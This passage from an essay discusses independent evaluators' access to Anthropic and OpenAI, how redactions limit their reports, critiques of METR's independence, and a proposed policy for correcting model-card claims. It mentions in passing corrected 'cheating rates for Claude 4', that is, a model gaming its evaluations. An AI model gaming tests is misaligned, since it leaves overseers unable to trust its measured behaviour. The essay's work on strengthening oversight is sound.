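Earlier terms were worse. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a standard confidentiality agreement, and stated at the top of its post that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. The previous November, OpenAI had written in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments help to validate its safety claims and "protect against blind spots". An assessment is much less useful for these purposes if the company can withhold it.

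On 15 October Anthropic announced an arrangement that gives METR much more freedom. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that they can publish their conclusions without a company veto, though Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it shows the evidence to evaluators who can report what they conclude. Evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the consulting firm Accenture. In November OpenAI announced its own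 agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins by stating that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, say that redactions had been made, and list in a table which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Its pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March had needed far fewer cuts. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from a few marked exceptions, METR left out nothing important to its conclusions.

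Mowshowitz wished for fewer redactions in the November report but accepted them as a condition of getting it at all. A redacted correction can warn readers that a claim is doubtful, but it doesn't give other researchers enough information to verify the correction.

Critics doubt that METR can hold Anthropic to account. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, written a month before the details came out, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, isn't independent, and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that a professional auditor with such ties would probably have to step aside. METR's November review is some evidence against these doubts, because METR told the public that Anthropic's models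 might have crossed a threshold when Anthropic had written "not yet". But Anthropic can still end the arrangement, and six people can't check everything. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat.

A correction policy could let an assessor post a one-sentence warning at once ("METR doubts this conclusion and will explain by 1 June"), even if the company asks for a delay or is still deciding what to redact. It could commit the company to answering publicly within 45 days, the same deadline as for any other report. The company could also promise to disclose when it ends an assessor's access and to let the assessor give its own account.

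### Objections

Whether readers get too many notices depends on the threshold for issuing one. Of the eight main changes to Anthropic's cards between September 2025 and June 2026, perhaps five would need a full notice under the test above: the cheating rates for Claude 4, the training statement for Opus 4.5, the BrowseComp scores, the effort setting for Fable 5, and the extent of red-teaming for Mythos Preview. That is about one every two months from the company that publishes the most corrections. The rest belong in the changelog.

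Even in a changelog, trivial entries can hide serious ones. Anthropic's paragraph on training and the chain of thought sat between entries about a repaired link and a figure number. The policy should require two lists, with material changes at the top in order of importance and all other changes below in order of date. A company could still put a serious change in the lower list, but outsiders could find it by comparing the old and new wording, and the misfiling would itself be a reportable error.

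A correction notice admits that the company made a false statement, and a plaintiff might use it, so company lawyers may object. But the facts in a notice like Plover's are already in the test log, which a court can order the company to hand over. An email showing that staff knew about the error for months and left it in place would look much worse than the notice. The notice doesn't need to discuss blame. COPE wants retraction notices to be objective and factual, as would a careful lawyer. Legal review is likely to make the stated cause vague, such as "a processing error", so the policy should require enough detail for another developer to check whether it has the same fault.

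The objection that strict rules will lead companies to publish less is harder to answer. A company that publishes only a few vague claims will seldom have to correct any. Samsonau makes the same argument about science, where people hide errors because admitting them is punished so severely. A policy can keep the penalty for small corrections low, and a developer that drops a claim because it can't state the uncertainty may be helping readers. But if Anthropic alone adopted all these rules, it would look the most careless and would have a reason to write shorter cards. Laws that require a safety report for each new model set a minimum, but a vague report can meet it. Customers and journalists could help by asking each company how many of its errors outsiders found first, because a company that publishes little and corrects nothing would have no good answer.
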